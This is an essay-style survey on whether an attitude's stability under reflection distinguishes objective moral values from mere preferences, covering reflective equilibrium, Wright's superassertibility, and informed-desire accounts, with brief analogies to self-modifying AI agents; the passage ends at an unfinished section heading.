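# Whether Stability Under Reflection Can Distinguish Objective Values from Preferences

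## The question and the terms it uses

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. A recurring idea is that a value is objective, or a moral belief true, if the person who holds it would still hold it after full and careful reflection. An attitude that would survive such reflection is called stable under reflection. Critics answer that a mere preference, even a monstrous one, can be just as stable.

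A person may prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate and also hold that slavery is wrong. Most people sense that these two attitudes differ in kind. The philosopher David Enoch, speaking in 3:16AM's *shameless realism goes robust*, asks readers to compare how it feels to disagree about eating meat and about chocolate and vanilla. Only the disagreement about meat feels like a dispute over facts. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, adds that people push others to share their moral judgements but seldom their opinion of ice cream. These observations describe how the two attitudes feel and how people act on them, but they don't explain what the difference consists in. One possible explanation is that the conviction about slavery differs from the preference for vanilla because it would survive reflection. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what these terms mean.

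### Attitudes and reflection

A belief represents something as being so, and it is mistaken if the thing is not so. A preference ranks one option above another without implying that others should rank them the same way. If a person prefers vanilla to chocolate, her preference is easy to confuse with her belief that she has it, which is about her own psychology. Don Loeb, in *Gastronomic Realism*, calls his dislike of green peppers a perfectly ordinary psychological fact, and people can get such facts wrong. If she always chose chocolate in blind tastings, she would have reason to doubt that she likes vanilla better, but the liking itself would not have been an error.

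"Value" can refer to an attitude or to its object. A person's values are the things she treats as worth pursuing or protecting, and by which she judges her other wants. The value of a thing is its worth. Whether a value is objective is a question about worth, but reflection can directly affect only the attitude. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of attitude valuing is. Valuing freedom might mean believing that freedom is good, or having a deep and steady preference for it.

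Reflection is revising one's attitudes in the light of information, argument, imagination and a check for consistency. Hopster gives an example that illustrates several of these. Laura takes the fact that a dish contains bluefin tuna as a reason to order it. In one version, she does not know that the species is endangered, and she withdraws the judgement when she finds out. In another, she knows this and accepts that one should not order endangered species, but does not connect the two until she thinks harder. In a third, it has never occurred to her that tuna might be something to avoid, since her parents regularly ordered it, and she later blames herself for not having considered it. A full account of reflection would have to include a procedure of reflection, which specifies the facts she learns, the order in which she learns them, the rules by which she revises her attitudes and the people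 she reflects with.

### Reflective equilibrium

The procedure moral philosophers use most is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described its core, without using the name, for logic and prediction. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman granted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous. In his view, the agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs.

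In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the same kind of adjustment to justice and called the result reflective equilibrium. The starting points are considered judgements, which a person makes when she knows the relevant facts, is calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), adds that she should hold them with confidence and that they should not shift over time, so a judgement must already be somewhat stable to serve as a starting point. Rawls's examples are the judgements that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, which he treated as provisional fixed points.

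The woman with the two attitudes can try this by looking for a principle behind her judgement about slavery. She starts with "no one may make another person work without consent". This rules out slavery, but it also rules out compulsory jury service, which she doesn't object to. It also allows someone to keep a man who willingly sold himself into slavery, which she still thinks is wrong. She could give up her judgements about these two cases, but instead she changes the principle to "no one may own another person", which fits her judgements about all three.

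If she stops there, she is in narrow reflective equilibrium, with a principle that systematizes roughly the judgements she began with. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* likens such principles to a grammar, which describes a competence that the speaker already has. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences. She might come across the principle that no one may own any creature that can suffer, find the case for it good, and change her mind about cattle farming, which had never troubled her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, everything is open to revision at this stage, including the judgements she started from.

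Rawls warned that reflective equilibrium is "not necessarily stable", since new cases or a closer look at the conditions might upset it. In a later essay, quoted in *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?*, he took the process to its limit and asked which moral conceptions "would survive the rational consideration of all feasible conceptions" and all reasonable arguments for them. This is much closer to what people mean by stability under reflection. No one has carried out such a process, and the method does not assume that anyone will reach its end point or that there is only one.

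### Three senses of "objective"

In the strongest usual sense, something is "objective" if it is stance-independent, meaning that it holds whatever anyone, actual or idealized, thinks or feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with a diamond that consists of carbon and is worth $1000. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone thought otherwise, but it would be worth more than $1000 if everyone thought it was. A stance-independent fact can still depend on minds. Slavery is wrong at least partly because enslaved people suffer, and suffering is a mental state, but slavery could still be wrong whatever anyone thought about it.

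In a weaker sense, a judgement is objective if the person who makes it can be wrong. Laura's judgement about the tuna is objective in this sense. On Hopster's account, she is wrong given her other judgements and the facts about the species, so her error does not require a stance-independent fact about what she ought to eat. Similarly, one buyer can misjudge the price of the diamond, even though the price depends on what people in general think.

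"Objective" can also mean the same from every standpoint. Hopster calls this standpoint-invariance, meaning that a judgement follows from everyone's outlook, however much those outlooks vary. It comes in degrees, since a judgement may follow from a wider or narrower range of outlooks. Standpoint-invariance and stance-independence don't imply each other. Someone might hold that different castes have different duties simply because of how the universe is. Those duties would be stance-independent but would vary from group to group. Conversely, every human being may well agree that the sight of a fire is a reason not to put a hand in it, and a philosopher can accept this while thinking that all such reasons come from our attitudes.

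It matters which sense is meant, because studies of ordinary opinion can blur them. Experimenters typically give people a list of statements and ask whether, when two parties disagree about one, at least one of them must be mistaken. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues that Hopster reports, most subjects classed the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but their answers treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. The figure for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday was between 60% and 85%. Hopster concludes that ordinary morality's commitment to objectivity is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about this research, because many of the studies seem to test whether people think that one moral truth holds for everyone, which leaves it unclear what they think about stance-independence.

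The main positions in metaethics differ over which of these senses, if any, morality can satisfy:

- Realism is the view that there are moral facts and that they are stance-independent.
- Constructivism is the view that there are moral truths, but that what makes them true is their following from a standpoint or a procedure of the right kind.
- Subjectivism is the view that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitude, so that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing".
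- Expressivism is the view that a moral judgement expresses an attitude akin to approval or a plan, without reporting that the speaker has it; quasi-realism is the attempt to earn talk of moral truth and error on that basis.
- Error theory is the view that moral judgements aim at truth and systematically miss it, because nothing in the world answers to them.

Definitions of realism vary. Hopster calls his own account antirealist, but concedes that it would count as realist for those who define realism as any defence of objectivity.

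### Three readings of the proposal

The proposal that stability under reflection distinguishes objective values from preferences can mean at least three things. Each meaning raises the questions of whether stability is sufficient (having it is enough) and whether it is necessary (nothing qualifies without it). A person may well answer yes to one and no to the other.

On the *evidence* reading, stability is a sign that a value is objective. The value is objective or not for some other reason, and reflection helps people to find out which. Write S for "this attitude is stable under reflection" and O for "the value it concerns is objective". Then S is evidence for O when

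P(S | O) > P(S | not-O),

that is, when attitudes to objective values survive reflection more often than other attitudes do. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten attitudes to objective values would survive and three in ten of the rest. Learning that an attitude is stable would then triple the odds that the value is objective. If both kinds survived equally often, learning it would change nothing.

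Stability is sufficient for objectivity if P(S | not-O) is zero. No attitude then survives reflection unless its value is objective, so the stability of the judgement about slavery would prove that slavery's wrongness is objective. Stability is necessary if P(S | O) is one. Every attitude to an objective value then survives, so if the woman lost her conviction while reflecting, that would prove the wrongness was not objective. These are the extreme cases, and stability can be useful evidence while falling well short of both. Treating stability as evidence suits realists, who think moral facts exist before anyone reflects on them, and it fits the use of reflective equilibrium to justify moral beliefs.

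On the *definition* reading, objectivity consists in stability, and so does the truth of a moral judgement. Slavery is then objectively wrong because the conviction that it is wrong would survive reflection, whereas on the evidence reading the conviction may survive because slavery is objectively wrong. If stability is sufficient in this sense, a judgement that passes has no further standard to meet and cannot be false. If stability is necessary, the right kind of reflection would reach and keep every moral truth. A complete definition needs stability to be both necessary and sufficient, so someone who accepts only one of these must explain what else objectivity involves.

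The introductory essay *What is Metaethics?* describes a family of theories on which "our considered opinions determine the moral facts", and constructivism is the clearest case. Hopster builds on the version that Sharon Street calls Humean constructivism. On that view, a person's judgement about her reasons is correct for her if she would still make it when ideally coherent, imaginative and informed, so she can be mistaken about her reasons. For the judgement to be objective, Hopster also requires that it follow from the standpoints of a diverse range of other people. The definition reading therefore has a personal form and a shared form, which can give different results in a given case. Neither form can provide stance-independence, because what an idealized person would still think is itself a stance.

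On the *classifier* reading, attitudes that survive reflection are beliefs and those that do not are preferences. If stability is sufficient for an attitude to be a belief, no preference survives, and a liking for vanilla that did survive would have been a belief all along. If stability is necessary, every belief survives, and if the woman's conviction about slavery gave way, it would have been a preference that she had mistaken for something else. The classification does not directly settle whether a conviction is true, since a belief can be false. An error theorist could accept the classifier reading, classify the conviction about slavery as a belief, and still hold that it is untrue. An expressivist could not accept the reading so easily if moral convictions do survive, because the test would then classify as beliefs attitudes that expressivists place nearer to preferences.

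## What it means for an attitude to be stable under reflection

All three readings depend on what it takes for an attitude to survive reflection, and writers on the subject use at least five different tests. The attitude may have to survive new information, fit the rest of a person's outlook in reflective equilibrium, be one she wants to have, survive every change she would count as an improvement, or be one she would insist on passing to any successor. An attitude that passes one test often passes the others, but it can pass any one and fail another, so the claim that objective values are stable may be true under one test and false under another.

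### Five tests

The simplest test is whether a person would keep the attitude whatever relevant facts she learned. Laura's judgement about the bluefin tuna fails this test if she drops it on learning that the species is endangered. A smoker's craving usually passes the test, because he can know everything about lung cancer and still want a cigarette just as much, though he may also wish he didn't.

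An attitude passes the test of reflective equilibrium if it fits the rest of the person's outlook. An attitude that passes can later fail, as the acceptance of cattle farming did when the woman with the conviction about slavery met an argument against it. According to the forum post *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, philosophers usually use the term for a temporary fit among a person's judgements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, and others on the same forum use it for a final state, much like the limit that Rawls described. The post's author reports having misread several discussions by assuming that everyone meant the final state.

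*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt 1971) distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire (Pomona College course notes on the article). Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, so that he can understand them, but who does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but lacks a second-order volition, which is a desire that some first-order desire should move one to act.

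Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants his craving to stop moving him, but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The wanton addict never considers whether he wants his craving. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that if a desire to abstain ever prevailed in the willing addict, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back. His craving passes the test of being wanted and the unwilling addict's fails, though the two cravings may be equally strong. But suppose the willing addict thinks the drug is harmless, and that if he learned otherwise he would seek treatment and be glad to lose the craving. Then he wants his craving today, but it would not survive changes he would count as improvements.

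Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping at the second order is arbitrary, since a person can also want, or not want, to have her second-order volitions. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that his original answer, an appeal to "decisive commitment", was "terribly obscure". The objection matters here because approval of a craving is also an attitude, and can be as hasty or ill-informed as the craving. Anyone who uses approval as a test of stability therefore also needs to know whether the approval is stable.

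Andy Egan calls a moral belief stable if it would survive every improving change, meaning any change in a person's outlook that she would count as making it better, such as gaining information or losing a bias. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) quotes a passage in which Simon Blackburn lists information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence among the things he admires. Surviving every improving change is more demanding than surviving new facts, because a person may also lose an attitude by growing up or by imagining someone else's life more vividly. But an attitude can be stable in this sense even if it doesn't currently fit the rest of her outlook. The woman's judgement about the man who sold himself into slavery did not fit her first principle, but if no change she would count as an improvement could shake the judgement, it was stable even before she changed the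 principle.

The remaining test comes from work on machines that can rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when choosing how to build a successor or modify its own code, it would build only a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. People can't edit themselves so freely, but they do choose schools, friends and habits partly for the kind of person these will make them. A religious believer might pass this test by refusing every choice that she expected to make her or her children lose their faith, yet still lose her own when she happens to read a history of her church. A liking for vanilla may be the reverse case. If a woman who likes vanilla sees nothing better about liking chocolate, no improving change will remove her liking for vanilla, but she might not mind becoming someone who likes chocolate more.

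### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Yudkowsky separates reflective stability from a weaker property, reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent like itself, and reflectively stable if it would approve of building only agents like itself. His example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. (Expected utility is the average score of the possible outcomes by the agent's standards, weighted by their probability.) Suppose the threshold is 100, and the satisficer expects 105 from building another satisficer and 180 from building a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Both options exceed the threshold, so the satisficer may build either, which makes it reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A machine that values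 only paperclips is reflectively stable in what it values, because it would build only successors that value the same thing.

Some agents are not reflectively consistent. Demski's *Understanding Trust* gives the example of causal decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. In Newcomb's Problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that she will also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Nothing she does after the prediction can change the contents, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and usually finds the closed one empty. If she could alter herself before the prediction, she would become someone who takes only the closed box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it. Demski thinks that an agent who would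 change how she decides is in some sense inconsistent, though he grants that requiring agents not to want such a change is a rather strict condition on rationality.

Human attitudes can also be consistent without being stable. A lukewarm vegetarian might be content to stay vegetarian and equally content to go back to eating meat. She approves of her attitude when she considers it, but her approval does little to keep it from changing. So when someone says, after some thought, that she is happy with her values, that is evidence that they are consistent, but it doesn't show whether she would have been just as happy with different ones.

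### Reflection as repeated revision

It helps to put this more formally. Let *s* be a person's whole outlook, meaning everything she believes, wants and approves of at a given time. Treat a procedure of reflection as a function *R* that takes an outlook to its revision. If she starts from *s* and keeps reflecting, she passes through the sequence

s, R(s), R(R(s)), R(R(R(s))), …

An attitude is stable from *s* if it is in *s* and in every later outlook in the sequence. Stability is therefore relative to a starting point and a procedure, and changing either may change whether an attitude is stable.

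An outlook s is a fixed point if R(s) = s, meaning that further reflection leaves it unchanged. Once an outlook reaches a fixed point, every attitude in it is stable. But an attitude can be stable even if the outlook never reaches a fixed point. For example, a person may keep changing her mind about taxation forever without coming to doubt that slavery is wrong. A fixed point is also an attractor if reflection moves nearby outlooks towards it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl and a marble balanced on top of a dome are both at rest, but only the marble in the bowl returns after a small push.

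Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote out a function of this kind for reflective equilibrium and ran it on a computer. In their model an agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and both consist of sentences from a fixed list. They score each combination by

Z = a × account + b × systematicity + c × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. Account measures how well the theory agrees with the commitments, systematicity measures how much the theory implies from how few principles, and faithfulness measures how far the agent has kept the commitments she started with. The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until neither step changes anything.

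Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends at a fixed point, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and the score never falls. But the agent may stop before reaching the best score, since some improvements would require her to change the theory and the commitments at once. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a numerical study of this model and three variants, found that rather few of the fixed points were full equilibrium states, in which the theory accounts for all of the commitments and nothing else. So an agent can finish reflecting, with no further revision to make, while her attitudes still fit together imperfectly.

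So far each outlook has had exactly one revision. Real procedures often permit several. When the woman's first principle clashed with two of her judgements, reflective equilibrium permitted her to revise either side. A starting point then leads to a branching set of paths, and the claim that an attitude is stable could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- On at least one permitted path from *s*, the person keeps the attitude at every step.
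- On every permitted path from *s*, she keeps it at every step.
- From every starting point and on every permitted path, people who have the attitude keep it, and people who lack it acquire it and then keep it.

The weakest claim is often close to trivial. If a person may choose what to give up whenever two of her attitudes conflict, she can protect almost any attitude by sacrificing others. The strongest claim would be more impressive, since it would mean that the attitude didn't depend on where people began, but it is also much harder to establish. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested a formal model of reflective equilibrium in simulations and found that it increased agreement without yielding a unique result. How much the starting point matters depends partly on the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts versions of reflective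 equilibrium that give a person's initial judgements some priority with a radical version, in which she may undergo a moral conversion and reject them.

### A toy model

A simple formula shows how two opposed attitudes can both be stable. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to freedom when it competes with security, so that she puts freedom first if *w* is above 0.5. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each round of reflection changes the weight to

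R(w) = w + w(1 − w)(2w − 1).

The factor 2w − 1 is positive when w is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so reflection strengthens whichever side she already leans towards, perhaps because she finds the arguments on that side more convincing. The factor w(1 − w) makes the changes small when w is close to 0 or 1. There is no evidence that anyone reflects by this rule.

| Starting weight | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
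|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, but only 0 and 1 are attractors. If some experience moves a person from 1 to 0.9, the next round brings her back up to 0.972. At 0.5 she would stay put unless something disturbed her. If a conversation moved her to 0.51, her distance from 0.5 would at first grow by about half each round, and she would be at 0.999 after twelve rounds. If the conversation moved her to 0.49 instead, she would end up at 0.001.

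Putting freedom first is stable from a starting weight of 0.6, even though the weight itself changes in every round. Putting security first is equally stable from 0.4. Two people who started with these weights could each truthfully say that they had reflected at length and only become surer. Their stability gives no reason to think that one has found an objective value and the other has a mere preference, because the same rule produced both results and only the starting weights differed.

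The same pattern occurs outside this formula. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) describes a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a self-modifying AI system that could have either of two properties and would want to keep whichever it had.

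*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points to a related difficulty for a person who stops reflecting once her morality is perfectly self-consistent. This stopping rule compares her outlook only with itself, so an error at the outset can lead to false convergence. In the toy model, someone who has reached 0 or 1 can tell from this that she has finished, but not whether she started on the right side of 0.5, or whether there is a right side.

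### Outlooks that never settle

Reflection may also have no stable point to reach. In another of Bykvist's cases, a person is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that hers falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If she stays unmarried, she will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist represents such cases with a grid of numbers, positive for a life that the person favours and negative for one that she disfavours. One of his grids fits the case as follows:

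| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| While married | −2 | 0 |
| While unmarried | 8 | 6 |

In each row, the life she is not leading has the higher number. If she acted on her preference every time, she would keep marrying and divorcing forever. Under *R*, the preference for being married leads to the preference for being unmarried, which leads back again. There is no fixed point, and neither preference is stable, wherever she starts.

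Allowing for degrees of preference makes little difference. Let *w* now be the strength of her preference for being married, and let R(w) = 1 − w. R has a fixed point at 0.5, where she is indifferent, but if she starts at 0.8, she alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent in the model of Beisbart and colleagues cannot cycle like this, because a single score governs every step. The person considering marriage has no such score, since her standards change with her situation.

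People gain information partly through experience, and a procedure that excluded it would leave out much of what there is to learn about marriage. This is a reason to count getting married as part of reflection, even though the preferences of the woman in Bykvist's example change because of how she lives, whether or not she thinks about it. Bykvist himself is asking which life would be better for her.

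A better reply is that she should take account in advance of how her preferences will change. Bykvist thinks this works in some cases. A bachelor may want to be married only on condition that he would still want it afterwards, and if he learns that he wouldn't, he will stop wanting it. Personal ideals don't depend on this condition. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred wants to be married whether or not he will favour it later, just as a person can want to be honest in the future even if by then he will have become dishonest and not care. Bykvist sees no guarantee that such attitudes would converge under idealization. So a philosopher who defines a person's objective values as the ones she would have at the end of reflection must either show that reflection ends or say what her values are if it doesn't.

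### Approving each step and approving the end

Even when reflection settles, a person may approve of every step and still object to where the steps lead. Suppose the woman who starts at 0.6 in the toy model is a moderate who thinks security should always count for something. She approves of moving to 0.648 because it seems a small correction. At 0.648 she approves of moving to 0.716, and so on. After six rounds she gives security almost no weight and is content with that, but she would have been appalled if someone had shown her this outlook at the beginning. This can happen because her standards shift a little with each step, and she judges the next step by the new ones.

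A person can approve of an endpoint without approving of every step towards it. A newly bereaved man may hope to be at peace with his loss eventually. Some months later, he may feel that to stop grieving would be a betrayal, and refuse to go any further.

Ridge finds a similar ambiguity in the idea that a belief would survive any "course of improving changes". The phrase doesn't specify when the believer must judge the changes to be improvements, so Ridge distinguishes three kinds of stability. A belief has endgame stability if she would keep it through any series of changes that she would regard as improvements at the end of the series. It has from-now stability if she would keep it through any series that she regards as improvements by her present standards. It has each-stage stability if she would keep it through any series in which she regards each change as an improvement when she makes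 it.

The religious believer's faith could have from-now stability but lack each-stage stability. Suppose she now thinks that studying scripture in the original languages would improve her and that reading sceptical historians would corrupt her. If studying scripture would not by itself end her faith, her faith may well have from-now stability. But her studies might teach her to respect historical evidence, and she would then think that reading the historians would improve her too. If reading them would end her faith, her faith lacks each-stage stability.

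Ridge prefers the each-stage reading, because a believer whose belief is stable in this sense has no rational way to abandon it. But this reading allows the kind of drift that leads the moderate to an outlook she would have rejected. From-now stability avoids this because it uses the person's present standards to assess every change, but those standards may include the mistakes that reflection ought to correct. For example, the believer's faith has from-now stability largely because she has decided in advance not to read the historians.

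## Accounts on which moral truth is what would be retained

Anyone who defines truth or value by what survives reflection has to specify who reflects, what they keep and which changes count as improvements. Some philosophers have in mind a community of inquirers that continues indefinitely. Others have in mind a single traveller who gains full knowledge of his own physical condition, or a society that has been revising its rules since the Stone Age.

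### Truth as what inquiry would keep

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. His example was the speed of light, which scientists measured by unrelated methods. Their results differed at first, but Peirce expected them to converge as the methods improved. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), called a statement true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for knowing. He compared these conditions to a frictionless plane, which engineers can approximate but not build. He added that a statement would have no truth value if both it and its denial could be justified under the best possible conditions.

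Both definitions refer to an endpoint, which inquiry may not have. Crispin Wright proposed a definition that does without one in his book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), and Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, applies it to morality. A statement is assertible in a given state of information if the accepted standards for statements of that kind justify someone in making it. A statement P is superassertible if

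there is a state of information *i* such that P is assertible in *i* and in every enlargement or improvement of *i*.

In *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, Hoffmann quotes a fuller version, which also requires that some warrant for P survive any scrutiny of the warrant's source. A historian can lose her warrant for a claim by finding a document that contradicts it or by learning that her source was a forgery.

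Before Laura learns that bluefin tuna is endangered, "there is nothing wrong with ordering bluefin tuna" is assertible for her. It stops being assertible when she finds out, so her warrant for it was not the lasting kind that superassertibility requires. "It is wrong to fish a species to extinction for pleasure" may well be superassertible. Laura can at most have good reason to think that her warrant for this statement will last, because nobody can check every possible improvement to her information. But a statement can be superassertible even if inquiry never ends, just as an attitude can be stable even if the person's outlook never reaches a fixed point.

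A definition of truth should not make a statement and its denial both true. Superassertibility avoids this if any two states of information have a common improvement, since that improvement would have to justify both. Where improvement means learning facts, a common improvement seems likely to exist, because two people can pool what they know. This is less certain where improvement includes becoming more sensitive or mature. In the toy model, the people who start at 0.6 and 0.4 move steadily apart, and each might well think the other's outlook is getting worse. If they have no common improvement, "freedom matters more than security" could be superassertible from one starting point and its denial from the other.

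### Why Wright thinks this can be truth in ethics

Wright wants such a notion because he is dissatisfied with the usual ways of rejecting moral realism. He thinks error theory would make moral argument a kind of bad faith, since nobody could rationally let opinions she regarded as superstition constrain what she did.

Wright's objection to expressivism concerns logic. Someone who accepts that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then conniving at stealing is wrong, seems to make a mistake in reasoning if he does not disapprove of conniving. On an early proposal of Simon Blackburn's, the conditional premise expresses approval of disapproving of conniving if one disapproves of stealing. The person would then only lack an attitude he approves of having, which is a failure to live up to his values rather than a mistake in reasoning. Wright grants that expressivists have since made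 other proposals, but he thinks a critic of realism should not have to depend on their success.

Wright's alternative, in *Comrades against Quietism* (1998), is a less demanding account of truth, on which any predicate that satisfies a short list of platitudes is a truth predicate. Two of these platitudes are that to assert something is to present it as true, and that a statement can be justified without being true. Another is that a true statement corresponds to the facts, which Wright takes to mean only that things are as the speaker claims. On this account, moral judgements can be true or false because people negate them, reason from them and hold them to agreed standards.

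Superassertibility satisfies several of these platitudes easily. It differs from present justification, which new information may overturn, and a superassertible statement never stops being superassertible. The difficult platitude is that "P" is true if and only if P. If slavery were wrong but nobody could ever recognize this, "slavery is wrong" would not be superassertible. Wright therefore offers superassertibility as an account of truth only for subjects whose truths people can in principle recognize. Comedy seems to be such a subject, because it makes little sense to suppose that a situation is funny but no human being could ever see this. He thinks many people would say the same of moral quality. Some would not, such as those who ground morality in the will of God or in social consequences too complicated for anyone to calculate.

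This restriction answers much of Hoffmann's criticism. He imagines a black hole containing some amount of a particular kind of matter. A statement of the exact amount could be true even though no information could ever escape to justify it, so Hoffmann infers that truth and superassertibility are different properties. This is convincing for black holes, but Wright never proposed the definition for them. Hoffmann also thinks that people can conceive of a false statement that keeps its warrant forever. That possibility is more serious for ethics, and it is also a challenge for Blackburn, who explains moral error in terms of what improving changes would remove.

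Timothy Williamson, in a critical study of *Truth and Objectivity*, used a short argument to show that hardly any area of discourse meets Wright's restriction. Let *q* be "Caesar's cook acted wrongly one morning", and consider the claim that *q* holds and nobody ever has warrant for *q*. Nobody could have warrant for this whole claim, because warrant for its first half would make its second half false. So the claim is not superassertible and, if truth is superassertibility, not true. By classical logic it follows that if *q* holds, someone at some time has warrant for it. This is hard to believe, since people have surely done wrong without anyone ever having reason to think so.

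Wright replied in *Critical notices*, by Moser, Ingram and colleagues (1994). He points out that the claim that nobody will ever have warrant for a moral judgement is not itself a moral judgement, so it is not one of the distinctively moral claims for which he proposed the definition. He also holds that classical logic fails where truth depends on available evidence and evidence may not settle every question. Without classical logic, the argument does not establish that anyone ever has the warrant. The reply works best for general principles. But whether the cook acted wrongly depends on what he did, which nobody can now find out, so Wright has to say that warrant was available to someone in the right place, even if no one was there.

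### Value as what an informed self would want

Three accounts of value start from the question of whether a person would still want something if she knew more about it. They concern desires, whereas Wright's account concerns statements.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Suppose a young woman wants to be a doctor only because her parents spoke of every other job with contempt. She would picture a doctor's ordinary week, the work she might do instead, and how little her parents knew about it. If the desire faded, it was irrational. The procedure relies only on facts and logic, so nobody may praise or shame her, or tell her what is worth wanting. Brandt accepted the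 surprising consequence that a desire too deeply rooted for any information to remove counts as rational, however it began.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) argues that something is good for a person if a version of him with full information and unlimited powers of imagination would want him to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this and would want him to want clear liquids. Lonnie's good depends on what Lonnie-Plus would advise, which can differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a guidebook, since he already knows everything in it, but he might still want Lonnie to carry one. Railton regards himself as a realist, and he traces the advice to facts about Lonnie's body that were true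 before anyone asked for advice. For moral rightness, he replaces the individual's informed self with a standpoint that counts everyone's interests equally.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he meant the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On his view, to value something is to desire to desire it, so Frankfurt's unwilling addict may crave a drug without valuing it. To find out whether solitude is a value, people would have to imagine a solitary life as fully as they could and then notice whether they desired to desire it.

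Lewis's "we" begins with the speaker and people like her, and he allows that people with different dispositions may have different values. He found it disturbing that the theory makes value depend on how we happen to be. Had we been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, they would have been values. Fixing "we" to people as they actually are avoids this result, since seasickness is then worthless even in a world whose inhabitants value it. Lewis thought this made the worry harder to state but did not remove it.

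None of these philosophers defines a person's good in a way that requires everyone's informed self to want the same things, though Michael Smith does hold that there are moral reasons only if such selves would converge. Enoch asks why someone who thinks value comes from our attitudes should prefer the idealized ones. Brandt and Railton at least give an answer that ordinary people would recognize, since Lonnie would stop wanting the milk if he knew what it would do to him.

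### Kitcher's progressive codes

In Philip Kitcher's account, whole societies do the reflecting. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that ethics began as a social technology. Early humans lived in small groups whose members could respond to one another's needs but often failed to. These failures caused constant trouble, and rules helped to remedy them. For Kitcher, a change in a society's code is progressive if it makes the code do this kind of job better. A moral statement is true, on his definition, if the corresponding rule would enter a code through progressive changes and stay there through an indefinite series of further ones.

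A traditional realist would say that the abolition of slavery was progress because slavery was already wrong and people had finally seen it. For Kitcher, abolition was progress because it remedied an enormous failure to respond to the needs of enslaved people, and "slavery is wrong" is true because no later progressive change would bring slavery back. His definition of truth has the same form as Wright's, with codes in place of states of information. The main difference is that Kitcher can say what an improvement is without first deciding which moral statements are true.

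Kitcher's account then depends on the function he assigns to ethics. That function can't be only to prevent quarrels, because a brutal caste system might do that for centuries. If the function is to make people respond to one another's needs, the caste system fails, but a defender of caste may reply that he never agreed to judge moral codes by that standard. Kitcher thinks the human past explains why ethics has this function. Someone can accept that historical claim and still ask why we should go on using ethics for what our ancestors needed.

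### Why lasting truth is not yet objectivity

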